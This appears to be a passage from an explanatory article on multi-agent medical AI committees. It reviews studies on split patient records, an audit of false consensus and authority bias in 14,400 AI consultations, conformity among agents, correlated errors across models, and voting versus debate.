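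On most of the models, the controller even beat agents that had received all the facts at once. Receiving the facts one at a time may help a weak model use them. But the comparison is not quite fair. Babu and colleagues seem to have tested the controller on only 45 of the 65 tasks, judging by the decimals in the scores. The controller also uses far more computing, because the full method may try every possible request before choosing one. A single agent with all the facts and the same computing might do just as well.

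None of these experiments included the strongest models of late 2026. The HiddenBench tasks are public, so a developer could test those models in an afternoon.

### When nothing is hidden

A hidden profile requires facts that only some members have, and most medical AI committees don't meet this condition. Wu, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *CoMMa* that the agents in these committees usually all receive the full patient record and differ only in their role prompts. MedAgents and AI Consilium work this way. Their agents may still overlook something in the record, but no agent can withhold a fact that the others lack.

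Hospital teams can't use this remedy as easily. A surgeon has no time to read everything the nurse, the pathologist and the GP have written about each of thirty patients, whereas a model can read it in seconds. Where the whole record fits into one request, the HiddenBench results support giving it to every agent, or to a single agent instead of a committee. Single agents with all the facts outperformed the ordinary discussions for nearly every model Li and colleagues tested.

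The problem returns when the agents can't all see the same record. A patient's scans may be at one hospital and her chemotherapy records at another. Privacy rules may prevent a hospital from sending identifiable notes to a company's model. A record covering twenty years of illness may be too long for one request, so a developer has to split it.

### Splitting an ordinary patient record

Splitting a patient's record between agents does less harm when the facts they all share don't point to a wrong answer. In *Right Answers, Wrong States*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave every agent the patient's demographic details and main complaint, divided the rest of the information between agents by clinical category, and asked multiple-choice questions about the patients. With GPT-4o, splitting the information lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 87.8% on questions that the shared facts were enough to answer,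 and from 91.0% to 79.7% on questions that needed the divided information.

These losses are much smaller than those in HiddenBench. The two studies used different models, tasks and forms of discussion, any of which could explain the difference, but a likely cause is that HiddenBench contains only tasks in which the shared facts are misleading. Developers who split records should probably expect results closer to those of Wan and colleagues in most cases, with an occasional hidden profile in which the committee confidently agrees on the wrong plan.

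Accuracy on a single question can also hide how much information the agents have lost. Wan and colleagues asked the agents to write down everything they now knew about the patient and compared it with the original record. The completeness score fell from about 0.88 to 0.58 when the facts were split, much more than accuracy did. A cancer treatment plan draws on many more facts than the two or three that a narrow question may need.

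They also tested newer models, but with false statements added to both the common information and one agent's private facts. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 96.8% with the full, correct record to 86.2% on one set of questions and 79.7% on the other. Gemini 3.5 Flash fell from about 96% to between 81% and 84%. These drops combine the effects of false information and of splitting the facts among agents, so they can't show how much splitting alone harms a newer model's accuracy.

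Errors that did not affect the first answer could affect later ones. Wan and colleagues took 100 cases in which the agents had answered correctly but had a false fact in their joint notes. They asked for a full clinical plan based on those notes, and 43 of the plans were inconsistent with plans based on the correct record. Some of the inconsistency may be ordinary variation between two plans for the same patient. Even so, a hospital that stores a committee's notes for the next consultation should check the notes as well as the answer.

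### What the agents need to send

If the agents can't share the record, the developer has to decide what they may exchange. Sharing an opinion, such as a vote or a probability, requires the least communication. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, worked out when this is enough. Suppose one agent knows which of two types of connector a customer ordered, and another knows which type the shop delivered. Each type is equally likely. Neither agent can tell whether the shop delivered the right type, so each correctly reports a probability of 50%. They learn nothing from exchanging these probabilities, but they would know the answer if they told each other the types.

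Chu and Shen measure the loss as the uncertainty left when the agents exchange perfectly accurate probabilities, minus the uncertainty that would be left if they exchanged the facts. In the connector example the loss is one bit, the whole answer to a yes-or-no question. The loss is zero when the agents have independent evidence about the same thing, such as readings from three separate sensors on one machine. A program can then combine their probabilities without loss, provided it counts their common information only once.

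They tested this with Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models on 60 tasks that involved matching an order to a product. Combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer 44 times, while passing on the facts gave it all 60 times. Many medical decisions resemble these tasks. If one agent knows which drug the oncologist wants to prescribe and another knows what the patient already takes, neither can recognise a dangerous interaction from the other's level of confidence, so a committee whose agents exchange only votes would miss it.

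When one agent has too many facts to send, having the other ask first can help. In another task, one agent held an error code and the other held a manual with 16 or 64 entries. Under a tight limit on message length, sending as much of the manual as would fit gave 74 correct answers out of 100. When the first agent sent the code and the second replied with the matching entry, all 100 were correct. The advantage disappeared when Chu and Shen compressed the manual to fit into one message. Asking first also didn't help the smaller Gemma model, because it failed to pass on the code in 32 of 50 exchanges.

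*PrivMeSA* (2026) describes a medical system that works this way to protect privacy. A model inside the hospital holds the patient's record. When it needs outside expertise, it writes a request to specialist agents that run on a remote model and can't see the record or one another. A specialist may request one more fact before answering, and the hospital's model may deny the request.

This is harder than looking up an error code, because the request doesn't show the specialist what has been left out. If it describes Mrs Hale's tumour and her breathing tests, a remote surgeon might use its one question to ask about her heart, since nothing suggests that her home life matters. The local model has the whole record but may not identify which detail would change a specialist's advice.

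The agents in CoMMa don't talk to each other. Each agent reads one part of the patient's record, such as the scans or the laboratory results, and converts it into numbers. The program combines these using weights learned from earlier patients. Every agent's numbers enter the calculation, so no part of the record can be left out. Wu and colleagues report that CoMMa predicted outcomes better than committees that debate in words, including on data from a tumour board that had treated 116 patients. But CoMMa was trained on cases with known answers, while the competing committees relied on prompts, so the training may explain the improvement. CoMMa also predicts only the outcomes its developers specified in advance, and it has no way to request a fact from the hospital that none of its agents has.

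## False agreement: an audit of 14,400 AI consultations

Agents that all have the same record can still settle on a wrong answer because none of them rechecks the record. Agreement reached without independently checking the evidence is called false consensus. Zhu and colleagues looked for it in the message logs of AI committees using MedAgentAudit, a method they first posted in October 2025 and have since revised.

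They tested six committee designs. Three of these are MedAgents, MDAgents and Multi-Agent Conversation. The other three work as follows:

- ColaCare gives its agents fixed clinical roles and has them review a synthesiser's draft.
- HealthcareAgent has three safety supervisors check a first analysis for ethical problems, emergencies and medical errors.
- ReConcile has no synthesiser. Its agents read one another's answers, and the program then takes a vote weighted by each agent's confidence.

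Within each committee, one base model ran every agent.

The questions came from six public collections, three of text and three of medical images, with 100 from each. Running the 600 questions through six designs and four models gives 14,400 consultations. In about 1,900 of them, MDAgents classed the question as basic and gave it to a single agent, so roughly 12,450 involved a committee.

Zhu and colleagues collected 3,600 separate logs to build a list of failures. GPT-5.2 read 720 of these, along with the correct answers, and described what had gone wrong. Two clinical experts sorted its descriptions into ten types. Two experts then labelled another 360 logs and found no new types. For the audit itself, a second model, Gemini-3-Flash, read each consultation at fixed points and checked whether a given failure had occurred, without influencing the discussion.

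The committees were no more accurate than single models, although they used far more computing. The published scores add up to 73.3% correct for the committees and 73.7% for the same models answering alone.

### The ten failures

Physicians checked 20 of the auditor's positive verdicts for each type of failure. The last column shows how many they agreed with.

| Failure | Share of consultations | Physicians agreed (of 20) |
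|---|---|---|
| Agents repeat their initial views | 98.42% | 17 |
| Specialist knowledge not used | 42.73% | 12 |
| Authority bias | 28.76% | 13 |
| Assigned specialty does not fit the question | 22.71% | 19 |
| Synthesiser contradicts its earlier answer | 18.53% | 16 |
| Unsupported observations | 16.63% | 13 |
| Conflicts left unresolved | 9.33% | 14 |
| Contradictory reasons ignored | 5.48% | 17 |
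| Correct minority suppressed | 5.11% | 14 |
| Image or question ignored | 4.59% | 17 |

Each percentage covers only the consultations in which that failure could occur. ReConcile, for example, has no synthesiser to show authority bias.

An unsupported observation can mislead the other agents even when the first answer is right. In one consultation, an agent correctly identified part of a skull bone but mistook the specimen's label for a surgical clamp. The agents then discussed the picture as a scene from an operation and all agreed on the wrong answer. On image questions, this kind of error affected 58% of consultations with the small model Qwen-3VL and 8% with Gemini-3-Flash.

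The figure for unused specialist knowledge is harder to interpret. The auditor is told to count a failure when an agent calls a lesion "red" and a specialist would write "erythematous", so the measure partly reflects vocabulary. Stifini and colleagues found no detectable relation between vocabulary and whether an answer matched a tumour board's. The rate was also highest, at 91%, in HealthcareAgent, whose reviewers are safety supervisors, not medical specialists.

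### Two scans

In one consultation about a CT scan of the pelvis, two agents kept to answer A in the second round, while the agent labelled "Radiology" chose B. The synthesiser chose B because of the label, without checking the image.

A hospital team usually has good reason to follow the radiologist on a scan, because the radiologist has trained for years to read scans and has probably studied this one for longer than anyone else in the room. In the AI committee, the same model produced all three opinions from the same image, so the "Radiology" label gave the synthesiser little reason to prefer that agent's reading.

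The second consultation was about whether a patient's ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain, were enlarged. The radiology agent said they were, and noted possible pressure from a mass. The cardiology and internal medicine agents said they were normal. The synthesiser acknowledged the disagreement and that imaging expertise was relevant, but chose "normal" because two of the three agents supported it. The ventricles were enlarged, and all three physicians who reviewed the consultation called it a failure.

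Always following the radiologist would have corrected the second case, and always following the majority would have reversed the first. Neither rule involves looking at the scan again, which the synthesiser failed to do both times.

Following the majority is still often a reasonable policy. Suppose three agents are each right 80% of the time and make their errors independently. Two wrong agents outvote a correct one in 9.6% of cases (3 × 0.8 × 0.2²), but two correct agents outvote a wrong one in 38.4% (3 × 0.8² × 0.2). Majority voting therefore overrules some correct agents but is still more accurate than any single agent. Agents that share a base model tend to make the same errors, so voting improves their accuracy less than this example suggests.

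The 5.11% rate for suppressed minorities is also hard to judge because Zhu and colleagues do not report how often a correct agent was in the minority. Many consultations were unanimous from the start. If a correct agent was in the minority in 6% of consultations, the synthesisers overruled it about 85% of the time, but if it was in the minority in 20%, they overruled it only about a quarter of the time.

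### What the auditor called authority bias

The overall rate of 28.76% hides large differences between models.

| Model | Text questions | Image questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1% | 22.6% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 2.7% | 34.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 13.9% | not tested |
| Qwen-3 and Qwen-3VL | 34.0% | 56.7% |
| GLM-4.6V | not tested | 64.4% |

The two strongest models rarely showed it on text. A developer using a current model on written records should therefore expect a rate well below 29%. The image results are more concerning. A synthesiser may rely more on labels when it can't easily check the evidence.

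The authority bias category covers deferring to a role, but also favouring an answer because it is long or full of jargon. This may explain why the auditor found authority bias in 25% of Multi-Agent Conversation's consultations. That system tells all its agents to act as general medical experts, so none has a specialist's title for the others to defer to.

Even when agents had titles, the titles may not have affected the answer. One consultation concerned a baby who was well at birth but fell ill after starting baby food. The paediatrics, genetics and neonatology agents all diagnosed an inability to process a sugar in milk. The baby had already tolerated milk for months, so the more likely cause was fructose, which is in many baby foods. The synthesiser accepted the agents' diagnosis and cited the neonatology agent's support. The auditor and the physicians called this authority bias, but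 because all three agents had made the same mistake, a synthesiser that ignored titles could easily have given the same answer.

An audit of logs can't separate these possibilities, but a simple experiment could. For Mrs Hale, a developer could give the synthesiser the same three opinions several times, changing only who appears to have written them. If the synthesiser recommends surgery when the argument for it carries the surgeon's name but not when it carries the oncologist's, the label has changed the decision.

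### What counts as repetition

A consultation counts as a failure if a single contribution adds nothing new, so a rate of 98.42% does not mean that the discussions were almost worthless. In most of the designs, three agents each reviewed the first opinions or the draft. The auditor judged 87% of the individual contributions repetitive. At that rate, the chance that at least one of three independent reviews is repetitive is 99.8% (1 − 0.13³). Even if only half of all reviews were repetitive, 87.5% of consultations would count as failures.

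Repetition can also be harmless. If three agents have correctly identified a benign cyst, a reviewer has little to add, and a doctor at a hospital meeting would just say "agreed". Contributions were most repetitive (91%) on the licensing exam questions, which single models answered correctly 90% of the time.

But the reviewing agents were nearly as repetitive (86%) on the specialist examination questions, where single models were right only 41% of the time. This comparison is better evidence of a problem than the headline rate, because it shows that agents were barely more critical when the answer was more likely to be wrong.

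One consultation asked whether an ultrasound scan beforehand makes it easier to put a tube into a vein in the neck. In the study the agents had to interpret, the scan helped the 52 patients whose vein was hard to see, but not the other 188. All three agents answered "yes" based on the smaller group, but the correct answer was "maybe". The radiology reviewer then repeated the point about the smaller group and added general remarks about good practice.

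Review did correct a wrong answer in another case. The question was whether being in a helicopter makes it harder to insert a breathing tube. An agent first said no because the success rates did not differ significantly. On review, it noted that 30 attempts were too few to dismiss two tubes placed in the gullet by mistake, and that speed matters as well as success. It changed its answer to yes.

### The auditor and the physicians

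Zhu and colleagues sampled 400 of the auditor's verdicts, half positive and half negative, and had three physicians judge each case without seeing the auditor's verdict. Measured against the physicians' majority judgment, the auditor's F1 score was 0.845. F1 combines the share of the auditor's positive verdicts that were right with the share of real failures it identified, and a perfect score is 1.

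The auditor flagged a failure where the physicians did not in 48 cases, and missed one they had identified in six. Zhu and colleagues attribute this imbalance to the auditor's stricter standards for whether a claim has support and whether a contradiction has been resolved. The instructions may also contribute, since they direct the auditor to look for one named fault at a time. Some of the categories are also vague. The physicians agreed only moderately with one another about authority bias (a kappa of 0.48, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so a stricter reader could reach a different verdict without being careless.

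If the physicians rejected the same share of positive verdicts across the whole audit, the estimated rate of authority bias would fall from 29% of consultations to about 19%. This correction is rough because it rests on 20 verdicts and the physicians judged single steps, not whole consultations.

The auditor may not have overcounted rare failures. It found a suppressed minority in 4.7% of the steps it checked for one, and the physicians rejected six of the 20 positive verdicts they saw. They found no missed cases among 20 negative verdicts, but 20 is far too few to rule out misses in 1.5% of the steps the auditor cleared. Since it cleared over 95% of the steps, that many misses would cancel out the false alarms.

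The auditor also ran on Gemini-3-Flash, one of the models it was auditing. If the model misreads an image when acting as an agent, it may misread it the same way when auditing and report no fault.

### Does deference grow with each round?

Zhu and colleagues report authority bias in 35.30% of first-round drafts, rising to 63.23% in the second round and 68.75% in the third. On its face, this suggests that agents defer more the longer they talk.

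But the drafts in each round come from different sets of consultations. The auditor checked 4,802 drafts from the first round, 310 from the second and 96 from the third. Nearly all came from MedAgents and ColaCare, which stop as soon as every reviewer accepts the draft, so only consultations with unresolved disagreement went on to later rounds. A synthesiser has more reason to rely on an agent's title when the agents disagree.

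Any increase in the share of image questions or weaker models in the later rounds explains very little of the difference between rounds. If each model had kept its first-round rates of authority bias on text and image questions, about 37% of second-round drafts would have shown the bias.

The remaining possible explanation is the difficulty of the individual cases, which the published totals can't separate from a real increase in deference. The auditor found authority bias in 1,695 first-round drafts and 196 second-round ones. All 196 could come from the same consultations as the 1,695, in which case deference did not grow in any of them. A real increase is also plausible, because the synthesiser reads its own earlier report in the second round and may treat it as settled. Comparing the first and second drafts of the 310 or so consultations that continued would show whether deference grew.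 Zhu and colleagues have published the logs, so anyone could do this.

Authority bias also rose less at the decision steps, where the committee gives its answer. It went from 21% in the first round to 34% in the second and 36% in the third.

The same caution applies to the rate of suppressed minorities, which rose from about 4% to 17–19% in later rounds. Unanimous committees, which have no minority to suppress, had mostly stopped by then.

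### Status, fear and groupthink in hospitals

Hospital staff also accept claims without checking them. The usual explanations are status, fear of speaking up and groupthink, and the evidence for them in clinical teams is uneven.

Experiments have tested the effect of status most directly. In *An Experimental Study in Nurse-Physician Relationships* (1966), Charles Hofling and colleagues had an unknown doctor telephone 22 nurses and order twice the maximum dose of an unfamiliar drug. Twenty-one were about to give it when a researcher stopped them. Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson repeated the test in 1977 with a drug the nurses knew, and let them consult colleagues. Only two of 18 followed the order. Deference to rank depends heavily on whether people know enough to object and have someone to ask. Team meetings meet both conditions, so the first experiment probably exaggerates the problem there.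 Evidence from actual meetings, such as surgeons' large share of the talk, is only observational.

The evidence on fear comes mostly from surveys. *Making It Safe* (Ingrid Nembhard and Amy Edmondson, 2006) surveyed staff in 23 neonatal intensive care units. Members of higher-status professions felt safer speaking up, and the gap was smaller where leaders invited other people's views. This makes fear a credible cause of silence, but a survey can't show which decisions would have changed if people had spoken up.

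Groupthink has the weakest support. Irving Janis introduced the idea in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972) to explain how close-knit groups of American officials suppressed their doubts to preserve unity. He relied on historical cases such as the Bay of Pigs invasion, and chose many of them because they had ended badly. Laboratory tests have since given mixed results. Writers on patient safety often mention groupthink, but few researchers have measured it in clinical teams. When a tumour board agrees within two minutes, its members may be suppressing doubts, or the case may be routine.

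### Why an agent gives way

Fear and group loyalty are poor explanations for an agent's behaviour, because it has no career to protect and no colleagues to face the next day. Several other causes could produce the same behaviour.

Training is one possible cause of false agreement. Developers adjust language models using people's ratings of their replies, and people tend to rate agreement favourably. A model that has learned to agree with its user may also agree with other agents, because their messages reach it in much the same form. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, telling the stronger agent to be less agreeable restored part of its influence, which gives this explanation some support.

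Role labels may also cause false agreement. In the text that models learn from, people normally defer to radiologists about scans. A model that has learned this pattern would defer to an agent labelled "radiologist" even when that agent has no extra skill. The committee's procedure can push towards agreement too. If the program keeps asking for votes until every agent says yes, agents can end the process by accepting the draft, whatever their reasons.

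Changing one's answer can also be reasonable. Social psychologists distinguish between people who conform because they think the others may be right and people who conform to be accepted. The first is often sensible, as long as the others formed their views separately. *Conformity in Large Language Models* reports that every model tested moved towards the majority, whether or not its own first answer was correct, and did so more when it was less certain. We would expect an agent that uses other opinions as evidence to rely on them more when it is uncertain. Relying on them becomes a fault when they are copies of one another, because the agent then counts the same evidence several times.

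In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues studied an agent that reads its peers' views and makes the final decision, much as a synthesiser does. Its accuracy fell when more peers argued for a wrong answer, when those peers ran on more capable models, and when their arguments were longer. Because the researchers varied these conditions themselves, their experiments provide stronger evidence of cause than Zhu and colleagues' audit. The effect of length also supports counting a preference for long answers in the audit.

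*An Empirical Study of Group Conformity in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes more than 2,500 debates in which a neutral agent heard both sides and adopted the position closest to its own. The neutral agent tended to join the majority, but one agent on a large model could sway it more than a group of agents on smaller models. A medical committee that mixed strong and weak models might therefore resist a mistaken majority of weak agents, but it would also be more easily misled by the strong agent's mistakes.

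Small biases can grow as agents read one another's responses. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* models this with the mathematics physicists use to describe how many small interactions can suddenly produce large-scale agreement. Experiments on tasks such as investment advice matched the model's predictions, and mixing agents that behaved differently made a biased consensus less likely. If every agent in a medical committee slightly preferred surgery, the committee could unanimously recommend it with more confidence than any agent would have had alone.

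Counting changed answers is not enough to measure conformity, because a model asked the same question twice may change its answer without reading anyone else's. A fair test needs a comparison group of agents that reconsider alone. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna) compared debate among copies of one model with a single model working in isolation. Debate often did worse on hard questions because the agents conformed to one another's answers until they agreed. Having a model reconsider its answer alone may therefore provide much of the benefit of review without the pressure to agree.

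Making agents resist their peers only partly solves the problem, because an agent that never changes its mind also rejects good corrections. The reviewer in the helicopter case, for example, was right to change its answer. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) tried two remedies, giving agents more developed personas and having them reflect on their answers. A developer testing either remedy should count both the good and the bad changes it prevents.

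### Appointed and sincere dissenters

People have long tried to prevent false consensus by appointing a devil's advocate, someone whose job is to argue against the favoured option. Research on human groups suggests that this works less well than real disagreement. *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent* (Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers, 2001) compared groups that had a sincere dissenter with groups in which someone had been told to play the part. Sincere dissent led to more and better solutions, even when the role-player made similar arguments. Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey (2002) found a similar difference when groups of managers chose what to read before a decision. Groups usually prefer material that supports their first choice, and real disagreement reduced this tendency more than a devil's advocate did.

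There are at least two likely reasons. Listeners can discount an objection if they know that the speaker had to make one. A sincere dissenter also tends to disagree because of something they know or have noticed, and an appointed dissenter may have no such reason. The first reason applies to an AI committee only if the other agents can see the dissenter's instructions. The second applies fully when every agent has the same record and the same base model.

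Developers have nevertheless tried appointing a dissenter to medical AI committees. In *Silence Is Not Consensus*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025) added a "catfish agent" that challenges the other agents when they agree too quickly. It intervenes more forcefully on difficult cases and adjusts its tone to suit the discussion. The system outperformed the single models and committees tested against it on nine collections of medical text questions and three of image questions. This is encouraging, but exam questions have one correct answer, and a dissenter could still delay or unsettle a sound treatment plan when several options are reasonable. To show that the dissent itself caused the improvement, researchers would also have to compare the catfish agent with an extra agent that reviews the case just as often but isn't told to object.

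HealthcareAgent has three safety supervisors whose job is to find faults. Their reviews were less repetitive than those in most of the other designs, at 70% compared with 90% or more in MedAgents, ColaCare and ReConcile. HealthcareAgent also had the lowest rate of authority bias, at 10.6%, but it answered only 70.2% of the questions correctly, the worst result of the six designs and below the 73.7% for single models. The supervisors may not explain these results, because the design differs from the others in many ways and its single synthesis step gave the auditor fewer chances to find authority bias. But developers need to measure both audit results and accuracy, because a committee can do well on the first and worse on the second.

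Objecting on principle can also become a formality. One model in AI Consilium rejected every first draft but nearly always agreed in the end. In HiddenBench, dissenters helped only some models.

An AI committee comes closest to sincere dissent when an agent reaches a different answer before reading anyone else's. MedAgents and AI Consilium already collect these first opinions, so a developer could compare sincere dissent with assigned dissent directly. In one set of runs, an agent whose first answer differed from the majority's would defend it. In the other, the developer would instruct an agent that had agreed with the majority to argue for the same alternative. If the sincere dissenter corrected more errors and introduced no more new ones, the developer would do better to protect existing disagreements than to manufacture them. A unanimous committee would have no disagreement to protect,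 so a developer who wanted a real second opinion would have to look outside the model that produced the first.

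## Copies of one model on the same panel

A second opinion is useful because people who work separately are unlikely to make the same mistake. The French mathematician Condorcet worked out the arithmetic in 1785. Suppose five doctors each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, and one doctor's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. All five are right 17% of the time (0.7⁵), exactly four 36% and exactly three 31%, so the majority is right about 84% of the time. With nine such doctors, the figure rises to 90%.

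The gain depends on the errors being independent. If all five doctors learned a wrong rule from the same textbook, they will be wrong together whenever the rule applies, and a vote won't help. Agents that run on one base model share errors in much the same way.

### How many votes a panel is worth

A panel of n members whose errors have an average correlation of r is equivalent to n/(1+(n−1)r) independent members. The correlation is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the members always fail on the same cases. Five members with an r of 0.6 are equivalent to 5/3.4, or about 1.5, independent members. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces the formula to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on survey sampling.

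| Average correlation (r) | Five members | Nine members | Unlimited members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 9.0 | no limit |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| 0.4 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The formula comes from the variance of an average. Averaging n independent ratings divides the variance by n, but if the ratings have correlation r, the variance falls only to (1+(n−1)r)/n of its original size. The effective number of votes is the number of independent ratings that would reduce the variance by the same amount.

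This assumes that the members are about equally reliable, have equal weight and are about equally correlated in every pair. The result also doesn't tell us how accurate the panel is, because the same r can produce different majority accuracies. Suppose five agents are each right 70% of the time and r is 0.6. If they all give the same answer on 60% of questions, as though copying one agent, and answer independently on the rest, the majority is right about 75% of the time. But r is also about 0.6 if 30% of the questions are hard for all of them, and each agent is right on 16% of the hard questions and 93% of the others. The majority is then right only 71% of the time, because most of the agents are usually wrong on the hard questions.

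Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that the average correlation between pairs of models doesn't determine how often all the models are wrong at once. That rate limits the accuracy of any vote, since a vote can't select a correct answer that no model gave. Chen tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems (5.2%), more than twice the rate predicted from the pairwise correlations.

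### Doctors who never meet

Several research groups have pooled diagnoses from doctors who worked alone, using a program to combine their answers. Any improvement therefore comes from having several opinions, not from discussion. Studies of hospital meetings have never separated these two effects.

Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015), in *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, pooled radiologists' readings of mammograms and found that the pooled readings were more accurate than those of the best radiologist. Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2016), in *Boosting medical diagnostics by pooling independent judgments*, examined when groups outperform their best member, using more than 20,000 diagnoses of breast and skin cancer by over 140 doctors. Groups did so when their members were about equally accurate, but not when their members' accuracy differed widely.

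If three independent doctors are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right 90% of the time. If one is right 90% of the time and the other two only 60%, the majority is right 79% of the time, because the two weaker doctors can outvote the best one. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Diagnoses* therefore recommends considering doctors' accuracy when forming groups, for example when two radiologists read the same mammogram separately.

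Diagnoses chosen from thousands of possibilities are harder to pool than yes-or-no readings. In *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019) used the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors read a written case and submit a ranked list of possible diagnoses. They combined the lists into one, weighting some entries more than others. Groups of two were more accurate than individual physicians, and accuracy rose with group size up to nine. Groups of non-specialists outperformed single specialists on cases from the specialist's own field.

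Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) added language models to such groups in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*. They gave 2,133 cases from the same platform to five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and combined the models' lists with those of physicians. Their program gave higher-ranked diagnoses more points and weighted physicians and models by their accuracy on a separate set of cases. Mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only physicians or only models.

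Four of the five models outperformed the average physician, but when a model's list of diagnoses left out the correct one, an individual physician named it 30% to 38% of the time, depending on the model. The models agreed with one another more than with the physicians, and the difference was largest when both answers being compared were wrong. A weaker physician could therefore contribute more than another strong model.

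The gain may be smaller today, because the models date from 2023 and 2024 and better ones leave fewer errors for a physician to correct. Zöller and colleagues also note that the platform's editors may choose cases for their teaching value, so the gains are probably an upper limit on what a clinic could expect.

### Different models, same mistakes

If copies of one model share its errors, using models from different companies may only partly solve the problem. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often different models make the same mistakes. One of their datasets contained the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random choices would have matched a third of the time.

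Part of that excess may come from the questions, because exam writers include wrong answers that would also tempt two unrelated people. But more accurate models were more likely to make the same mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A developer who picks the strongest models may therefore get less variety than they expect from using different companies.

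*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven companies. The models read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. The majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. Kohli estimated that the majority would have been right about 94% of the time if the models had the same individual accuracy but independent errors. On two similar sets of questions, the best single model beat the majority by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. In each of the three most similar pairs of models, the two models came from different companies.

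Kohli also made a rough comparison with people, in which ten human judges were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes. The comparison favours people, because the "right" answer in these tests was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and Kohli drew the human judges' answers from the same pool. Still, the result suggests that human errors are far from independent too.

Asking one model several times gives even less variety. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) tested 28 models on approving or rejecting items such as computer programs and solutions to maths problems. Repeated answers from one model had a median correlation of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84, while answers from models in different families had a mean of about 0.6.

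These figures can't be used directly in the formula, because Li and Hai estimated the correlation between hidden scores that they assume underlie each yes-or-no answer. For agents that are right between 50% and 80% of the time, a hidden correlation of 0.6 corresponds to an r of roughly 0.4, close to Kohli's result. The mean for repeated answers corresponds to an r of about 0.6. By this estimate, five models from different families count as about 2 votes, and five copies of one model count as 1 to 1.5.

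Adding more agents does not remove the errors they share. In the simplest version of Li and Hai's model, if each agent is wrong on 20% of cases and the hidden correlation between agents is 0.6, the majority would still be wrong on about 14% of cases, even with an unlimited number of agents.

### A vote against a debate

A committee usually discusses as well as votes, and the discussion might correct errors that a vote alone would not. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) had five copies of a model answer alone, then compared a simple vote on those answers with the result after debate. They tested nine versions of the debate, which lasted two, three or five rounds and varied in which copies read each other's answers. The table gives the best of the nine, which biases the comparison in favour of debate.

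| Percentage correct | One agent | Vote of five | Best debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, average of seven subjects | 72% | 77% | 74% |
| Llama3.1-8B, average of seven subjects | 62% | 72% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, professional medicine | 79% | 79% | 82% |
| Llama3.1-8B, professional medicine | 74% | 82% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, professional medicine with role prompts | 79% | 82% | 84% |

On average, voting did better than any version of debate. In simple arithmetic, a vote among copies of Qwen was right 99% of the time, while debates in which every agent read all the others' answers were right 67% to 76% of the time.

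Choi and colleagues explain this with a model that can be pictured as giving each agent a bag of counters, with one colour for each possible answer. The agent answers by drawing a counter at random, and after each round it adds a counter for every answer it has read. If 60% of the counters in all the bags have the correct colour, on average 60% of the new ones will too. Some debates drift towards the right answer and others away from it, but the expected share stays at 60%.

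The model gives every answer equal weight, regardless of the argument behind it. Debate could still help when a correct argument is easier to recognise than a wrong one, or when an agent supplies a fact that the others lack, as in the hidden profile tasks. In these tests, neither happened often enough to make debate better overall.

Professional medicine is a partial exception. Debate beat voting on those questions with Qwen, and giving the agents roles such as doctor and psychologist raised the scores of both methods. But with roles, debate's lead was about five questions. Some versions of debate did worse than voting, and debate had no advantage with Llama. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) also reports that the best procedure depends on the task. Requiring consensus improved results by 2.8% on knowledge questions, whereas voting improved them by 13.2% on reasoning questions. Medical exams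 test a lot of knowledge, which might explain why debate does relatively well on them.

The models in Choi and colleagues' main tests are small and old by current standards. A larger Qwen model gave a similar result on school mathematics, with 94.3% for the vote and 94.0% for the best debate, but the strongest models of late 2026 may not. A developer can check this easily, because a committee that already collects first opinions can count them as votes.

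### Mixed teams in clinical diagnosis

*Do Mixed-Vendor Multi-Agent LLMs Improve Clinical Diagnosis?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) directly compares mixed teams with teams of copies. Every team used the Multi-Agent Conversation design, with three doctor agents and a supervisor that writes the final list of diagnoses. In the mixed team, the doctors ran on OpenAI's o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In each of the other teams, all three doctors shared one of these models. No doctor had a specialist role, so the teams differed only in their base models.

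| | Rare diseases: first diagnosis correct | Rare diseases: correct diagnosis in top ten | Complex case reports: first diagnosis correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 37.6% | 56.4% | 32.1% |
| Best team of copies | 36.6% | 57.1% | 35.8% |
| Mixed team | 39.3% | 61.4% | 36.4% |

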